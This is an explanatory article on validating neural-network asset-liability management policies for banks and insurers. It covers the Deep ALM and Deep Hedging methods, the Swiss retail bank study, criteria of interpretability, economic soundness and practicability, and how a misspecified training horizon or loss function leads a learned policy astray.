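# Checking learned asset-liability strategies for interpretability and economic soundness before deployment

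## How a neural network learns to manage assets and liabilities

Asset-liability management (ALM) means choosing investments and borrowing so that an institution can meet its obligations and limit its losses when interest rates change. Banks, insurers and pension funds need it because what they own and what they owe respond differently to interest rates. Treasury departments have traditionally done this work with fixed rules, simple risk measures and judgement. Since 2020 researchers have trained neural networks to make the same decisions. They simulate thousands of possible paths for interest rates and adjust the network until its decisions score well across them. Before an institution uses such a network, its staff need to confirm that they can understand its decisions, that the decisions make economic sense and that a real treasury could carry them out.

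### What a bank has to manage

A retail bank takes deposits and makes loans. Many of the loans, especially mortgages, run for years at a rate set at the start. Many of the deposits have no maturity, so customers can withdraw the money whenever they like. The rate on these deposits follows the market, since a bank that pays less than its competitors loses depositors. So the bank knows roughly what its loans will pay, but has to guess what its deposits will cost and how long they will stay. The bank's equity is the value of everything it owns minus the value of everything it owes.

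Value here means present value, which depends on the yield curve, the interest rates at one moment for all maturities from overnight to decades. A payment of 100 due in ten years is worth about 90.5 today if the ten-year rate is 1%, and about 81.9 if it is 2%. The value of a payment due next month hardly changes. Duration measures this sensitivity as roughly the percentage fall in a position's value when rates rise by one percentage point.

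Suppose a bank has assets of 100 with a duration of 2.5, liabilities of 90 with a duration of 2.0, and equity of 10. If rates rise by one point, the assets lose 2.5 in value. The present value of the liabilities falls by 2% of 90, or 1.8, which offsets part of that loss. Equity therefore falls by 0.7, or 7%. The bank's interest rate sensitivity is this percentage change in equity when the whole yield curve shifts by one point. To bring it to zero, the bank would have to shorten the duration of its assets to 1.8 or lengthen that of its liabilities to about 2.8.

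A single sensitivity number for the whole curve can miss risks because rates at different maturities often move by different amounts. Treasuries therefore also compute sensitivity gaps, each of which is the change in equity when the rate at one maturity alone rises by one point. For example, a bank that would lose 0.5 from a rise at ten years and gain 0.5 from a rise at two years has an interest rate sensitivity of zero, but it still loses money if only long rates rise.

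Banks rarely aim for zero interest-rate exposure. Long-term rates usually exceed short-term rates, so a bank that funds long-term assets with short-term borrowing earns the difference, a practice known as maturity transformation. *Deep treasury management for banks* (Englisch, Krabichler and colleagues, 2023) describes the risk that when the yield curve shifts up, the bank pays more each time it renews its funding, while its existing loans still earn the old rate. ALM therefore has two conflicting aims, earning that difference and hedging against the shift, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

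Insurers and pension funds face a version of the bank's problem. Krabichler and Teichmann (2020), in *Deep Replication of a Runoff Portfolio*, argue that it carries over directly to insurers, with different regulation, less liquid hedges and more uncertain liabilities. What a life insurer or pension fund owes depends on the exact terms of each product and on how long people live, so longevity and pandemics matter alongside interest rates. A non-life insurer has to model both a year's claims and their settlement over several years. Pension promises also tend to run longer than the bonds that back them, and when they do, a fall in interest rates hurts the fund.

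### The usual method: a static replicating scheme

Most mid-sized retail banks handle uncertain deposits with a replicating portfolio. The treasury invests the deposits in bonds and picks maturities so that the bond income should rise and fall with the interest it pays to customers. Krabichler and Teichmann give a generic example with EUR 100 million.

| Maturity | Weight | Amount (EUR m) | Rolling tranches | Reinvested each month (EUR m) |
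|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10% | 10 | none | none |
| 1 month | 15% | 15 | 1 | 15.000 |
| 3 months | 15% | 15 | 3 | 5.000 |
| 6 months | 15% | 15 | 6 | 2.500 |
| 1 year | 15% | 15 | 12 | 1.250 |
| 5 years | 15% | 15 | 60 | 0.250 |
| 10 years | 15% | 15 | 120 | 0.125 |
| Total | 100% | 100 | 202 | 24.125 |

The bank splits its EUR 15 million in one-year bonds, for example, into twelve equal tranches of EUR 1.25 million, timed so that one matures every month. It reinvests the money from each maturing tranche in a new one-year bond at the current market rate. The other maturities work the same way, so the bank holds 202 tranches in all and reinvests about EUR 24 million each month. Of that sum, EUR 15 million comes from the one-month tranche, which matures in full every month. The EUR 30 million in five-year and ten-year bonds releases only EUR 0.375 million a month, so the long end of the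 portfolio adapts to new conditions very slowly.

The bank revises the weights only occasionally, based on past experience. Putting more weight on long maturities usually raises the yield but frees up less cash each month. Treasury departments typically add some hedges so that the durations of assets and liabilities roughly match, and a committee reviews the position, often monthly.

Krabichler and Teichmann, who are proposing a replacement, think this is far too crude, but they concede that banks have had good reason to keep using it. Even letting the weights vary from month to month creates a nested problem, because the best reinvestment today depends on what the bank will do at every later date, under every yield curve that might then prevail. Dynamic programming, the classical technique for such chains of decisions, splits the problem into simpler subproblems and solves those. The computation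 grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe the bank, and simplifying the bank enough to make it feasible may lose the improvement that the extra work was meant to bring.

### From hedging options to managing a balance sheet

The method for training such a network came from options trading. A bank that has sold an option hedges it by trading other instruments to offset the risk. The textbook method derives the right position from a model in which trading costs nothing and is always possible, and traders then correct the answer by hand. *Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Gonon and colleagues, 2018; published in *Quantitative Finance* in 2019) replaced the derivation with a neural network. At each trading date, the network takes in market prices, its previous position and any other information a trader might use, and outputs the position to hold next. The researchers simulated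 many market paths and computed the final result on each, which is the price received for the option plus trading gains, minus trading costs and the option's payout. They then adjusted the network to minimize a chosen measure of risk on that result.

Buehler and colleagues also proved that a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to the best possible strategy. The proof concerns what networks can represent and does not guarantee that training will find that strategy, so Krabichler and Teichmann call their strategies "convincing" and do not claim that they are optimal. Deep hedging has since become a research field. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) surveys extensions to rougher models of volatility, market impact and objectives that concentrate on extreme losses. It follows a design that trains directly on historical option data, without a simulator.

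Krabichler and Teichmann applied the method to ALM in 2020 and called the result Deep ALM. Both the old approach and the new one can be seen as policies, which are rules that turn the current state of the balance sheet and the market into a decision. The static scheme is a policy whose decisions barely depend on that state. A learned policy uses a trained neural network as its rule.

Their prototype was an early demonstration on an invented portfolio like one a non-life insurer might hold against old claims. Liabilities of 100 fell due over ten years. Each month the policy could buy six new bonds, with maturities from one month to ten years, and change its holding in a share index. At least 10% of assets had to stay in cash, and any shortfall cost 24% a year. Each of the 120 months had its own small network, with ten inputs (six yields and four facts about the balance sheet), two hidden layers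 of fifteen units and seven outputs. Each network had about 500 adjustable weights, for a total of some 62,000.

### Training, step by step

Training starts with simulated yield curves. A model called a scenario generator draws a new curve for every month up to the training horizon, when the simulation stops and the program scores final equity. Krabichler and Teichmann extracted the three patterns of movement that account for most historical changes in the curve and combined them with random shocks. Englisch and colleagues did much the same within the Heath-Jarrow-Morton framework, a standard way of modelling the whole curve that rules out riskless profits from combinations of bonds. An institution can therefore train a network without a long record of its own past decisions. The generator must be good, however, because the network learns about interest rates only from these curves, and any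 error in them can pass into the policy.

The program then simulates one possible future month by month. The network receives the state, and its outputs set how much the bank invests and how much it borrows at each maturity. The program books these transactions, reducing cash by the price of the bonds bought and increasing it by the proceeds of the bonds issued. Over the month, bonds and loans pay interest and principal, the bank repays its own debts as they fall due and covers its running costs, and customers take out new loans and place new deposits. The program then revalues every remaining payment using the new yield curve, recomputes equity as assets minus liabilities, and feeds the new state to the network for the next decision.

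At the horizon the program scores the whole path. The score is a loss, so lower is better. In the version that Englisch and colleagues used for training it is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\max\{0,\ (1+\mu)^{T}E_0-E_T\}\big)^2+\lambda\,\big((1+p)^2-1\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over simulated futures, and $\mu$ for the annual return target. Equity is $E_0$ at the start and $E_T$ at the horizon, $T$ years later. The first term is the squared shortfall of final equity below its target. If equity starts at 10 and the target is 4% a year for five years, final equity should reach about 12.2. A path that ends at 11.2 has a loss of about 1 from this term, and a path that ends at 12.2 or 15 has none.

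The second term penalizes breaches of limits. Here $p$ is the penalty accumulated along the path, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily penalties count against missed returns. To compute $p$, the program checks each limit at each date. If a ratio is on the wrong side by an amount $b$, the program multiplies $(1+b)^2-1$ by a weight for that limit and adds the product to the total. Where the minimum is 105%, a ratio of 100% gives 0.1025 before weighting, and a ratio of 95% gives 0.21, slightly more than double. Squaring the total again penalizes accumulated breaches even more heavily. The set-up does not forbid breaches, so a policy can break a limit if doing so gains enough elsewhere.

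The last step is gradient descent. The program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L(\theta)$ collects those rates of change and $\eta$ is the size of the step. This is possible because the researchers wrote the bookkeeping themselves, as a chain of operations that the software can differentiate. It can trace the effect of one weight on a bond purchase in March, on the cash position in April and so on to equity years later. Most reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has to manage without this, because the program can only try actions and record what follows.

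The Swiss study used 32 simulated futures for each adjustment to the network. During development, most models trained on the same 40,000 futures up to 100 times, allowing up to 125,000 adjustments. The researchers drew new futures throughout training, or at least in a final phase, for the models whose results they reported. A full run took eight to twelve hours on a weak processor.

Krabichler (2022) said in a conference presentation, *Deep Asset-Liability-Management*, that the network learns to act only for one starting balance sheet and one bundle of scenarios. This restriction keeps the computation manageable, but the institution has to retrain the network when its balance sheet, its rules or its view of interest rates changes materially.

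### The Swiss retail bank study

In the 2023 journal version of *A case study for unlocking the potential of deep learning in asset-liability-management*, Krabichler and Teichmann describe the work of Englisch and colleagues as a first step towards a technique fit for real ALM. The work is an early demonstration, but it models a whole bank. The four researchers developed it with an unnamed Swiss retail bank, and two of them worked in Swiss banking. The bank's data are confidential, and the code was private at publication.

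The starting balance sheet in *Deep treasury management for banks* has the same proportions as the example above: assets of 100, liabilities of 90, and equity of 10. The assets are 55 in mortgages, 20 in business loans, 20 in cash, and 5 in bond investments. The liabilities are 50 in deposits and 40 in borrowings. The program values everything at current market rates and ignores accounting conventions.

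Each month, the bank can buy bonds at 13 maturities (every full year from three to fifteen) and issue its own bonds at 16 (three months, and every full year from one to fifteen). The policy produces an amount for each, which makes 29 a month and about 1,700 over five years. The bank must hold every bond to maturity and cannot sell short, so it cannot undo a poor purchase. It receives 0.15 percentage points a year less than the fair rate on its investments and pays 0.15 more on its borrowing. Cash earns nothing, and when short-term rates are negative, cash above an allowance costs money. Each year the bank pays out half its profit as dividends.

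The model fixes customer behaviour in advance. The loan book grows by slightly more than 3% a year, non-maturing deposits by 4% and term deposits by 1%, whatever happens to interest rates. New mortgages run for two to twelve years, in proportions that the bank supplied. Non-maturing deposits earn 60% of a recent average of the six-month market rate, capped at 3%. The yield curve is the only source of randomness. It affects the loan book only if the six-month rate rises by more than two percentage points within a year, when the bank writes down its business loans by the excess. Loans are therefore almost deterministic, and because deposit volumes are completely so, the model cannot produce a run on deposits.

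Six limits enter the loss through the penalty $p$. The program checks the first five in the table, which follow regulatory requirements, every month and the return limit once a year.

| Limit | Requirement | Weight in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Equity at least 17% of risk-weighted assets | 2.5 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Liquid assets at least 105% of the net outflow in a 30-day stress | 1.0 |
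| Net stable funding ratio | Stable funding at least 105% of the amount the assets require | 0.2 |
| Minimum reserve | Cash at least 100% of the reserve that the Swiss National Bank demands | 1.0 |
| Interest rate sensitivity | Equity changes by at most 8.5% when the curve shifts by one point | 2.0 |
| Minimum annual return | Equity grows by at least CHF 6 million in the year | 0.002 |

Risk-weighted assets count each asset according to its riskiness, with business loans counted in full, mortgages at 35% and bonds at 10%. On the rounded starting figures, risk-weighted assets are about 40, so equity of 10 is 25% of them, comfortably above the floor. The sensitivity limit is tighter than it may look. The bank in the earlier example would pass with a sensitivity of 7%, but if its assets had a duration of 2.7 instead of 2.5, its sensitivity would be 9% and it would fail.

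The network has four hidden layers, with 512, 512, 256 and 128 units. Its inputs include the yield curve, compressed to three numbers, and condensed versions of the future cash flows from investments, borrowings, loans and deposits. It also receives the relative sizes of the main balance sheet items, the previous month's measurements against the limits, and the time elapsed as a fraction of the horizon. Because elapsed time is an input, one network can serve for every month, whereas the 2020 prototype needed a separate network for each month.

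Two features of the design matter for interpreting the learned policy. First, the network adjusts a fixed schedule of investments and borrowings, which the researchers optimised beforehand and which is the same in every scenario. The network's outputs are added to the amounts in this schedule, and any negative total is set to zero. Second, the researchers varied the goal during training. For each simulated path, the program drew a return target between 2% and 7% and a penalty weight $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 25, and gave both to the network as additional inputs. For evaluation, the researchers held the target at about 4% and $\lambda$ at 3.5.

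They trained separate networks for horizons of five and fifteen years and tested each on 1,600 yield-curve scenarios. Another version, for the five-year horizon only, adds interest rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a floating rate. In this version, the bank starts with no swaps and can enter them in either direction at six maturities from five to ten years, for up to CHF 100 million a month each way.

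## What interpretable, economically sound and practicable mean

In 2020 Krabichler and Teichmann named three things to assess before a treasury relies on a trained network: whether its behaviour is interpretable, whether it follows sound economic reasoning, and whether its strategies are viable in practice. They did not want just to "feed an utterly complex mathematical system into a powerful supercomputer" and see what came out. They called solutions that need unrealistic leverage or arbitrarily frequent trading "futile". The 2023 journal version repeats the passage almost unchanged, and neither version defines the three requirements or gives a test for them. They write that their own prototype "simply unveils hidden opportunities", but do not say what these were.

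### Interpretable

People use "interpretable" for understanding the network itself, for explaining a single decision, and for describing how a policy generally behaves.

The most demanding sense of "interpretable" is that a person can understand the network itself. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) applies a checklist from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton. A person should be able to step through the calculation in a reasonable time, each part should have an intuitive meaning, and there should be guarantees about how the training algorithm behaves. Neural networks fail the first two checks. The Swiss bank's network, for example, has more than 400,000 weights in the connections between its hidden layers alone, too many for a person to step through. For problems like these, the usual training method is also not guaranteed to converge.

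*TREX* (2026) calls an explanation of a single decision a local explanation. In one Swiss test scenario, for example, the policy with the five-year horizon bought a large amount of three-year bonds after two years, and in another it bought almost none. Englisch and colleagues suggest that the three-year rate in the second scenario was too close to zero to make bonds much better than cash. Raising only that rate would show whether they are right.

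A global explanation describes the general behaviour of the whole policy. For the fifteen-year Swiss policy, it might be that the policy invests mostly at three years, borrows mostly at ten, and keeps the interest rate sensitivity near zero until the last few years. A treasurer can use this description without knowing any of the policy's weights.

A designer can make a policy interpretable from the start by restricting it to a form that people can read, such as a decision tree, or someone can use a separate method to explain an opaque network after training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists readable policies, summaries and visual analysis as ways to explain a whole policy. Some summaries need no access to the network. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, describes a method for selecting varied episodes that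 show how the policy behaves.

After-the-fact explanations can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues warn that many are not robust and may give a false sense of security. Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, prefer to make the model itself interpretable. Their network must first estimate analysts' opinions of a company, then forecast the share's return from those estimates alone. It explained 10.5% of the variation in annual returns on new data, against 7.6% for a standard network. For monthly returns, however, the constraint made the forecasts worse.

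An opaque network may not be necessary for ALM. *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Asset-Liability Management* (Huang, 2025) tested a learning method on a simplified ALM problem in 200 randomised market scenarios. The method earned a higher average reward than six alternatives, which Huang attributes to learning the strategy directly rather than to complex neural networks.

Krabichler and Teichmann ask about the trained network's behaviour, not its weights. Supervisors have their own definitions of interpretability, but this focus on behaviour suggests a working one. A policy is interpretable if people who have studied it can predict roughly what it will do in a situation they have not yet seen, and can name the inputs that drive the decision. Prediction matters because almost anyone can invent a plausible explanation for a decision they already know.

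### Economically sound

A policy is economically sound if its decisions reduce a risk the institution actually faces, or earn a return it could actually collect, at a justifiable cost. Simulated profit is not the same as soundness, because it measures the result and not the reason for it. A policy can make money in simulation by taking a risk that the simulation leaves out.

Proven optimality is a separate property. An optimal policy is the best one for a particular loss function and scenario generator, either of which may be wrong. Nobody has proved optimality for Deep ALM anyway. Mathematicians usually accept a numerical method only with a proof that it reaches a given accuracy and a statement of how fast it gets there, and Krabichler and Teichmann expect to have neither. They aim instead for "convincing strategies", which should be realistic, clearly improve on current practice, hold up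 across repeated training runs, and do well on scenarios that the network has not seen. All of these criteria except realism concern the score, so a strategy could meet them and still be unsound.

### Practicable

A policy is practicable if a treasury could carry out its decisions with the information, instruments and market access it has. The policy may use only what the bank knows on the day. Cohen and colleagues point out that careless data preparation can leak future information into the inputs and make results look better than they are. They also note that the more inputs a model has, the more likely one is to be missing in live use.

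The trades must also be possible in the sizes the policy chooses. When Englisch and colleagues removed the caps on swap volumes, the policy responded more to the yield curve but built up impractically large swap positions. An early version was too restrictive, because the shortest borrowing available was a three-year bond. The bank could not renew its short-term debt, so the policy had to restructure the balance sheet in a way no real treasury would have needed to.

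### Properties that a treasury can test

A treasury can check a policy for properties that a sound policy should normally have, since nobody can test soundness in one step. Six such properties cover most of what a treasurer would look for.

| Property | Example in ALM | When a sound policy may break it |
|---|---|---|
| The hedge has the right sign | A bank that would lose from rising rates borrows at longer maturities | The bank keeps the exposure on purpose to earn the difference between long and short rates, or a liquidity limit forces a different trade |
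| More risk aversion means less exposure | A heavier penalty on bad years leads to fewer long-term bonds | A limit, such as the minimum of stable funding, already dictates the exposure |
| A higher trading cost means less trading | A wider spread on bonds leads to smaller purchases | The bank must trade to get back inside a limit |
| Small input changes cause small decision changes | A rise of 0.01 points in the five-year rate barely alters this month's borrowing | A limit is about to bind, or two choices are almost equally good |
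| Doubling the balance sheet roughly doubles the trades | With twice the loans, deposits, cash and debts, the bank borrows twice as much | Some limits are fixed amounts of money, or larger orders move the market price |
| No profit comes from a flaw in the simulation | The policy does not load up on a bond that the scenario generator misprices | Never, though a genuine profit can look like a flaw |

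The basic tool is the policy response, which is the change in the decision when one input changes and everything else stays fixed. If $\pi(x)$ is the decision in state $x$, the response to a change of size $h$ in input $i$ is

$$r_i(x)=\pi(x+h\,e_i)-\pi(x)$$

where $e_i$ picks out that one input. For the sign of the hedge, the tester makes the bank more exposed to rising rates and checks whether the response reduces the exposure. The Swiss policy with the five-year horizon seems to pass. In the two scenarios that Englisch and colleagues examined closely, it borrowed mostly at ten years in the early period whenever the bank stood to lose from a rise in rates. Looking at the total position instead of the response can mislead. In the version with swaps, the policy collected as many fixed-rate payments as the caps allowed. As a hedge against rising rates this has the wrong sign, but it is ordinary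 maturity transformation.

Smoothness also needs care, because a policy can achieve nearly the same result in many ways. Englisch and colleagues note that choosing a ten-year rather than an eleven-year bond can have a negligible effect on the loss. A policy might therefore switch from one to the other after a tiny change in rates, while the bank's risk hardly changes. For this reason, the tester should compare the resulting exposures and cash flows rather than the 29 separate amounts. A jump in the exposures themselves should be explained. Cohen and colleagues list outputs that vary sharply with inputs as a typical risk of machine learning, whereas hand-built models usually respond smoothly.

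Englisch and colleagues tested risk aversion on the Swiss network by changing its return target and penalty weight after training. Surprisingly, this made no significant difference to the strategy, because the network had not learned to respond to either setting. When they instead lowered the penalty for missing the minimum annual return, the policy chose more long-term investments. Equity then fluctuated more and ended higher on average, as the risk-aversion property predicts.

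Testing trading costs also requires retraining, because the Swiss researchers fixed the cost instead of giving it to the network as an input. Neural networks are sensitive to their random starting weights, so a fair test would train several networks at each cost and compare the groups. It should also count trading in every instrument, because a higher bond spread could push trading into swaps without reducing the total. Borrowing short-term and investing long-term through bonds cost the Swiss bank 0.30 percentage points in spreads, while a swap cost 0.02, and the policy traded far fewer bonds when swaps were available.

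The Swiss loss function depends on the size of the balance sheet. If every amount doubles, the squared shortfall below the target quadruples, but most of the penalties stay the same because they depend on ratios. When training a network on the larger bank, the loss function would therefore give most limits only a quarter of their former weight relative to returns, unless the researchers adjusted $\lambda$. The required annual profit of CHF 6 million would also become easier to reach. The existing network could also fail on the larger bank because it learned to act for only one starting balance sheet.

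Researchers can also build some of these properties into a network. Cohen and colleagues describe option-pricing networks with a built-in rule for scaling, and others whose output price can only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises. They caution that adding more constraints makes it harder to find good solutions during training.

The last property needs the most judgement, because some profits that look too easy are real. The fifteen-year Swiss policy funded most new ten-year mortgages with ten-year borrowing. Customers paid a larger margin over market rates than the bank paid on its own debt, so the bank earned the difference with almost no interest rate risk. Englisch and colleagues call this a risk-free profit. A treasurer would recognise it as ordinary banking, and the volume of new loans limits how much the bank can earn this way.

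### When the requirements come apart

An early version of the Swiss study used a loss function that penalised deviations from the equity target in both directions. With a target of 12.2, final equity of 15 would have had a loss of about 7.8, and final equity of 12.2 would have had none. When the target was unambitious, the learned policy raised equity in the first few periods, overshot in many scenarios and then took unprofitable actions to bring equity back down. This behaviour was interpretable and served the stated objective well, but it was plainly unsound. Because the behaviour was easy to understand, the researchers could see the fault, and they stopped penalising high returns.

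An experiment on option hedging shows how a strategy can score well for the wrong reason. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained networks to hedge a call option over 63 trading days in a simulated share market. They compared each network with delta hedging, the textbook rule that sets the number of shares by how much the option's price moves when the share price moves. The risk measure was the average loss over the worst outcomes, and they varied only the share of outcomes it covered. The average covers the worst 5% of outcomes at the 95% level and all but the best 1% at the 1% level, where gains therefore count almost as much as losses.

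| Level of the risk measure | Improvement in risk over delta hedging | Average profit from departing from delta hedging | Rank correlation with delta hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.37 | 1.37 | -0.27 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 1.37 | -0.27 |
| 85% | 0.13 | -0.04 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 0.12 | -0.37 | 0.97 |

The amounts are in the same units as the option's price, which was 3.16. The network trained at the 1% level had by far the best score, but its positions were almost unrelated to the delta hedge. It was mostly speculating rather than hedging, in a market where the share gained an average of 0.06% a day. Kim and colleagues quote the term "Clever Hans" phenomenon for models that are right for the wrong reason, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

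François and colleagues found this by subtracting the benchmark's position from the network's and studying the difference as a separate strategy. They tested whether this strategy was a statistical arbitrage, meaning that it needs no starting capital and is safer than doing nothing according to the risk measure. The strategy met this definition at levels up to 20%. It narrowly missed it at 50%, although the network behaved in almost the same way, so a check for formal arbitrage alone would not have flagged this behaviour.

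Buehler and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that a learned hedge can mix a true hedge with a strategy that exploits apparent opportunities in the simulated market. To prevent this, they adjusted the probabilities of the simulated paths until no instrument offered an expected gain beyond its trading costs. *Multi-Asset Spot and Option Market Simulation* (2021) similarly builds a simulator in which share prices have no predictable trend. François and colleagues suspect that removing formal arbitrage may not be enough, given their result at the 50% level. In ALM this remedy has a further drawback, because earning the difference between long and short rates is one of the bank's aims. If the designer removes every expected gain from the simulation, training rewards the network less for earning that difference.

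The network trained at the 95% level comes close to the remaining case, a sound rule that nobody can state. It lowered the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 3.22 to 3.10. Its departures from the delta hedge lost money on average, as expected of extra protection. A linear function of the delta hedge accounts for about 81% of the variation in its positions. The remaining variation also seems to help, but no short formula describes it. By the definitions above, this policy looks sound and is partly interpretable, since a trader could predict most of what it will do. A treasury with a policy like this would want to know how large, in money, the unexplained part of its positions can become when markets are under stress.

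### Whether good results in enough scenarios settle the matter

Krabichler and Teichmann consider it a "common misunderstanding" that deep learning is an incomprehensible black box. They reply that anyone can check the network's performance on an arbitrarily large set of scenarios, and they call this one of the most striking features of Deep ALM. They even conclude that the intensive validation that traditional models needed becomes obsolete. Written out in full, with the steps that they leave implicit, the argument is:

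1. What matters about a policy is how well it performs.
2. A program can calculate its performance in any scenario without anyone looking inside the network.
3. The bank can generate as many scenarios as it likes, including ones that the network did not train on.
4. Performance in those scenarios shows how the policy would perform in reality.
5. So the bank does not need to understand the network.

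The claims about calculation and the supply of scenarios are correct, and they answer one version of the worry, that nobody can check a neural network at all. But they do not set Deep ALM apart from older methods. Krabichler and Teichmann note that their simulation can also run any traditional portfolio. The claim that only performance matters is weaker, because the network with the best score in the option experiment had mostly stopped hedging.

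The argument breaks down at the step from scenarios to reality if all the scenarios share one set of assumptions. Let $\bar L_n$ be the average loss over $n$ test scenarios, $L_{\text{sim}}$ the average over all the futures that the generator could produce, and $L_{\text{real}}$ the loss to expect in the real world. Then

$$\bar L_n-L_{\text{real}}=(\bar L_n-L_{\text{sim}})+(L_{\text{sim}}-L_{\text{real}})$$

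The first bracket is sampling error, which typically becomes ten times smaller when the number of scenarios $n$ is 100 times larger. The second bracket is the error in the assumptions, which does not depend on $n$.

Krabichler and Teichmann trained the 2020 prototype on 10,000 scenarios and tested it on another 10,000 from the same generator. In all 20,000, shares had an expected return of 5% a year and a volatility of 18%, and no bond ever defaulted. A million more scenarios from that generator would have had the same features. Similarly, no number of Swiss scenarios would contain a run on deposits. Cohen and colleagues point out more generally that simulated training data hide an additional layer of model risk. Such data do not cover the full range of market conditions, so the network does not learn good answers for new ones.

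A defender could reply that "any number of scenarios" should include scenarios from other generators and hand-designed stress scenarios. That is a much better argument, and Krabichler and Teichmann partly make it. Later in the same paper, they call the gap between model and real world "a crucial research topic" and propose testing how strategies respond to changed assumptions. The 2023 version also suggests using neural networks to search for adverse scenarios. But all of this is intensive validation, which was supposed to be obsolete. It also works better with some understanding of the policy. For example, Englisch and colleagues explain the heavy early borrowing in their study by the fact that most simulated rates rise. A bank that knows this about its policy knows to test it on falling rates.

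Krabichler also wrote the more cautious Swiss study, with three other researchers. They call in-depth validation "essential", partly to understand the rationale behind the proposed decisions, and expect that banks may at first use Deep ALM only to recommend decisions.

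## Whether the network was given the right goal

A network can solve its stated problem well and still be useless to a bank, because the people who wrote the loss function left out something the bank cares about. Let $G(\pi)$ measure how well a policy $\pi$ serves the bank's real aims. Call the policy that serves them best $\pi^*$, the policy that minimises the stated loss $\pi_L$, and the policy that training actually produced $\hat\pi$. Then

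$$G(\pi^*)-G(\hat\pi)=\big[G(\pi^*)-G(\pi_L)\big]+\big[G(\pi_L)-G(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the goal error and the second is the learning error. More scenarios, a larger network or longer training can reduce only the learning error. Nobody can calculate $G$ for a real bank, because no bank has written down everything it wants, so an auditor has to look for goal error in the policy's behaviour.

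### One bank, two horizons

The clearest example is the training horizon in the Swiss study. Apart from the penalties for breaking limits, Englisch and colleagues scored each path only by equity on the last day. The loss function therefore leaves out the later years, when the bank would have to rearrange any awkward balance sheet it ended with. Rearranging would be slow and costly because the bank pays a spread on every trade and cannot sell its bonds. The omission could be harmless for a bank able to trade freely at the market rates the program uses to value positions, since it could rearrange its balance sheet the next day without losing equity.

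The policy trained on a five-year horizon borrowed about CHF 1 billion in the first month of every scenario and kept the money in cash. In most scenarios it then invested nothing for many months. At year two it usually bought large amounts of three-year bonds. In the last two years it built up short-term borrowing, and in the fifth year it left the bank exposed to a rise in interest rates.

The simulation's horizon explains the purchases at year two. Three years was the shortest maturity the bank could buy, and a three-year bond bought at year two matures when the simulation ends. It repays in full whatever the yield curve is that day, whereas the value of a bond bought later would still depend on the final curve.

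The bookkeeping probably explains part of the short-term borrowing. The bank pays 0.15 percentage points a year above the fair rate, and the value of these extra payments is deducted from equity on the day it borrows. The deduction is roughly 1.5% of the amount borrowed for a ten-year bond and about 0.04% for a three-month bond. Borrowing for ten years in year five therefore lowers the score at once, while most of the benefit would come after the horizon.

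The policy trained over a fifteen-year horizon invested and borrowed similar amounts from month to month, much as real treasuries do. It also kept more liquidity, with a median liquidity coverage ratio of 123% near the end of its horizon, compared with 110% for the five-year policy and a required minimum of 105%. But it still had end effects. In its last years it replaced long-term borrowing with short-term borrowing, and it left the bank exposed to rising rates for the last three years.

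### Two ways to detect the effect

One test is to plot both policies against relative time, the fraction of the horizon that has passed. On this scale, the durations of their investments and borrowings follow similar paths. The five-year policy became exposed to rising rates after about four years and the fifteen-year policy after about twelve, which is 80% of the horizon in both cases. The researchers chose these horizons, so a bank has no reason to time its exposure by them. If both networks had found the best strategy for the bank, their decisions would match by calendar year.

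Englisch and colleagues report that removing the network's input for elapsed time, measured as a fraction of the horizon, does not solve the problem, because the network can estimate the time from its other inputs. A much simpler strategy is better evidence that the horizon itself matters. It has no neural network or time input and uses the same mix of maturities every month. It invests at shorter maturities than it borrows when optimised for five years, and at slightly longer maturities than it borrows when optimised for fifteen.

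The other test is to run the fifteen-year policy on the five-year scenarios. The researchers stopped the program after 60 months instead of 180 but left the clock on its fifteen-year scale, so that it read one third at the end of year five. Englisch and colleagues report these results:

| Result at year five | Policy trained to five years | Policy trained to fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Average equity, as a multiple of starting equity | 1.153 | 1.128 |
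| Average equity in the worst 5% of outcomes | 1.093 | 1.046 |
| Average penalty for breaking limits | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Average annual growth of equity, after dividends | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Bulk purchase of bonds at year two | Yes | No |
| Large short-term borrowing near the end | Yes | No |

The steadier policy lost on every measure in the five-year problem, so Englisch and colleagues conclude that the optimisation worked and the problem was misspecified. If the steadier policy had won, bad training would have been the obvious explanation for the odd trades. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison does not show that each odd trade raised the score. They could test this by forbidding the purchases at year two, retraining, and seeing how much the score falls.

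The five-year policy did well on 1,600 scenarios that it had not trained on, so this is not ordinary overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples and does worse on new ones. The new scenarios also stopped at year five, so they rewarded the same behaviour. The usual remedies for overfitting, such as more data or a smaller network, would not change that reward.

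### Telling a wrong goal from poor training

A wrong goal and poor learning can produce the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires comparing that behaviour with the optimal policy. In the teaching example in Jueng (2026), *Q-Learning Lab*, a program learns to cross a five-by-five grid to a goal worth 10 points while avoiding pits worth −10. If a student changes the value of a pit to +5, the program starts moving into pits. It does so because it has explored too little, although it appears to be correctly following a bad reward. With later rewards discounted, walking to the goal is worth about 6.4 points from the start, and a pit only about 4.0. If the student raises the pit's value to +20, moving into it becomes the optimal choice.

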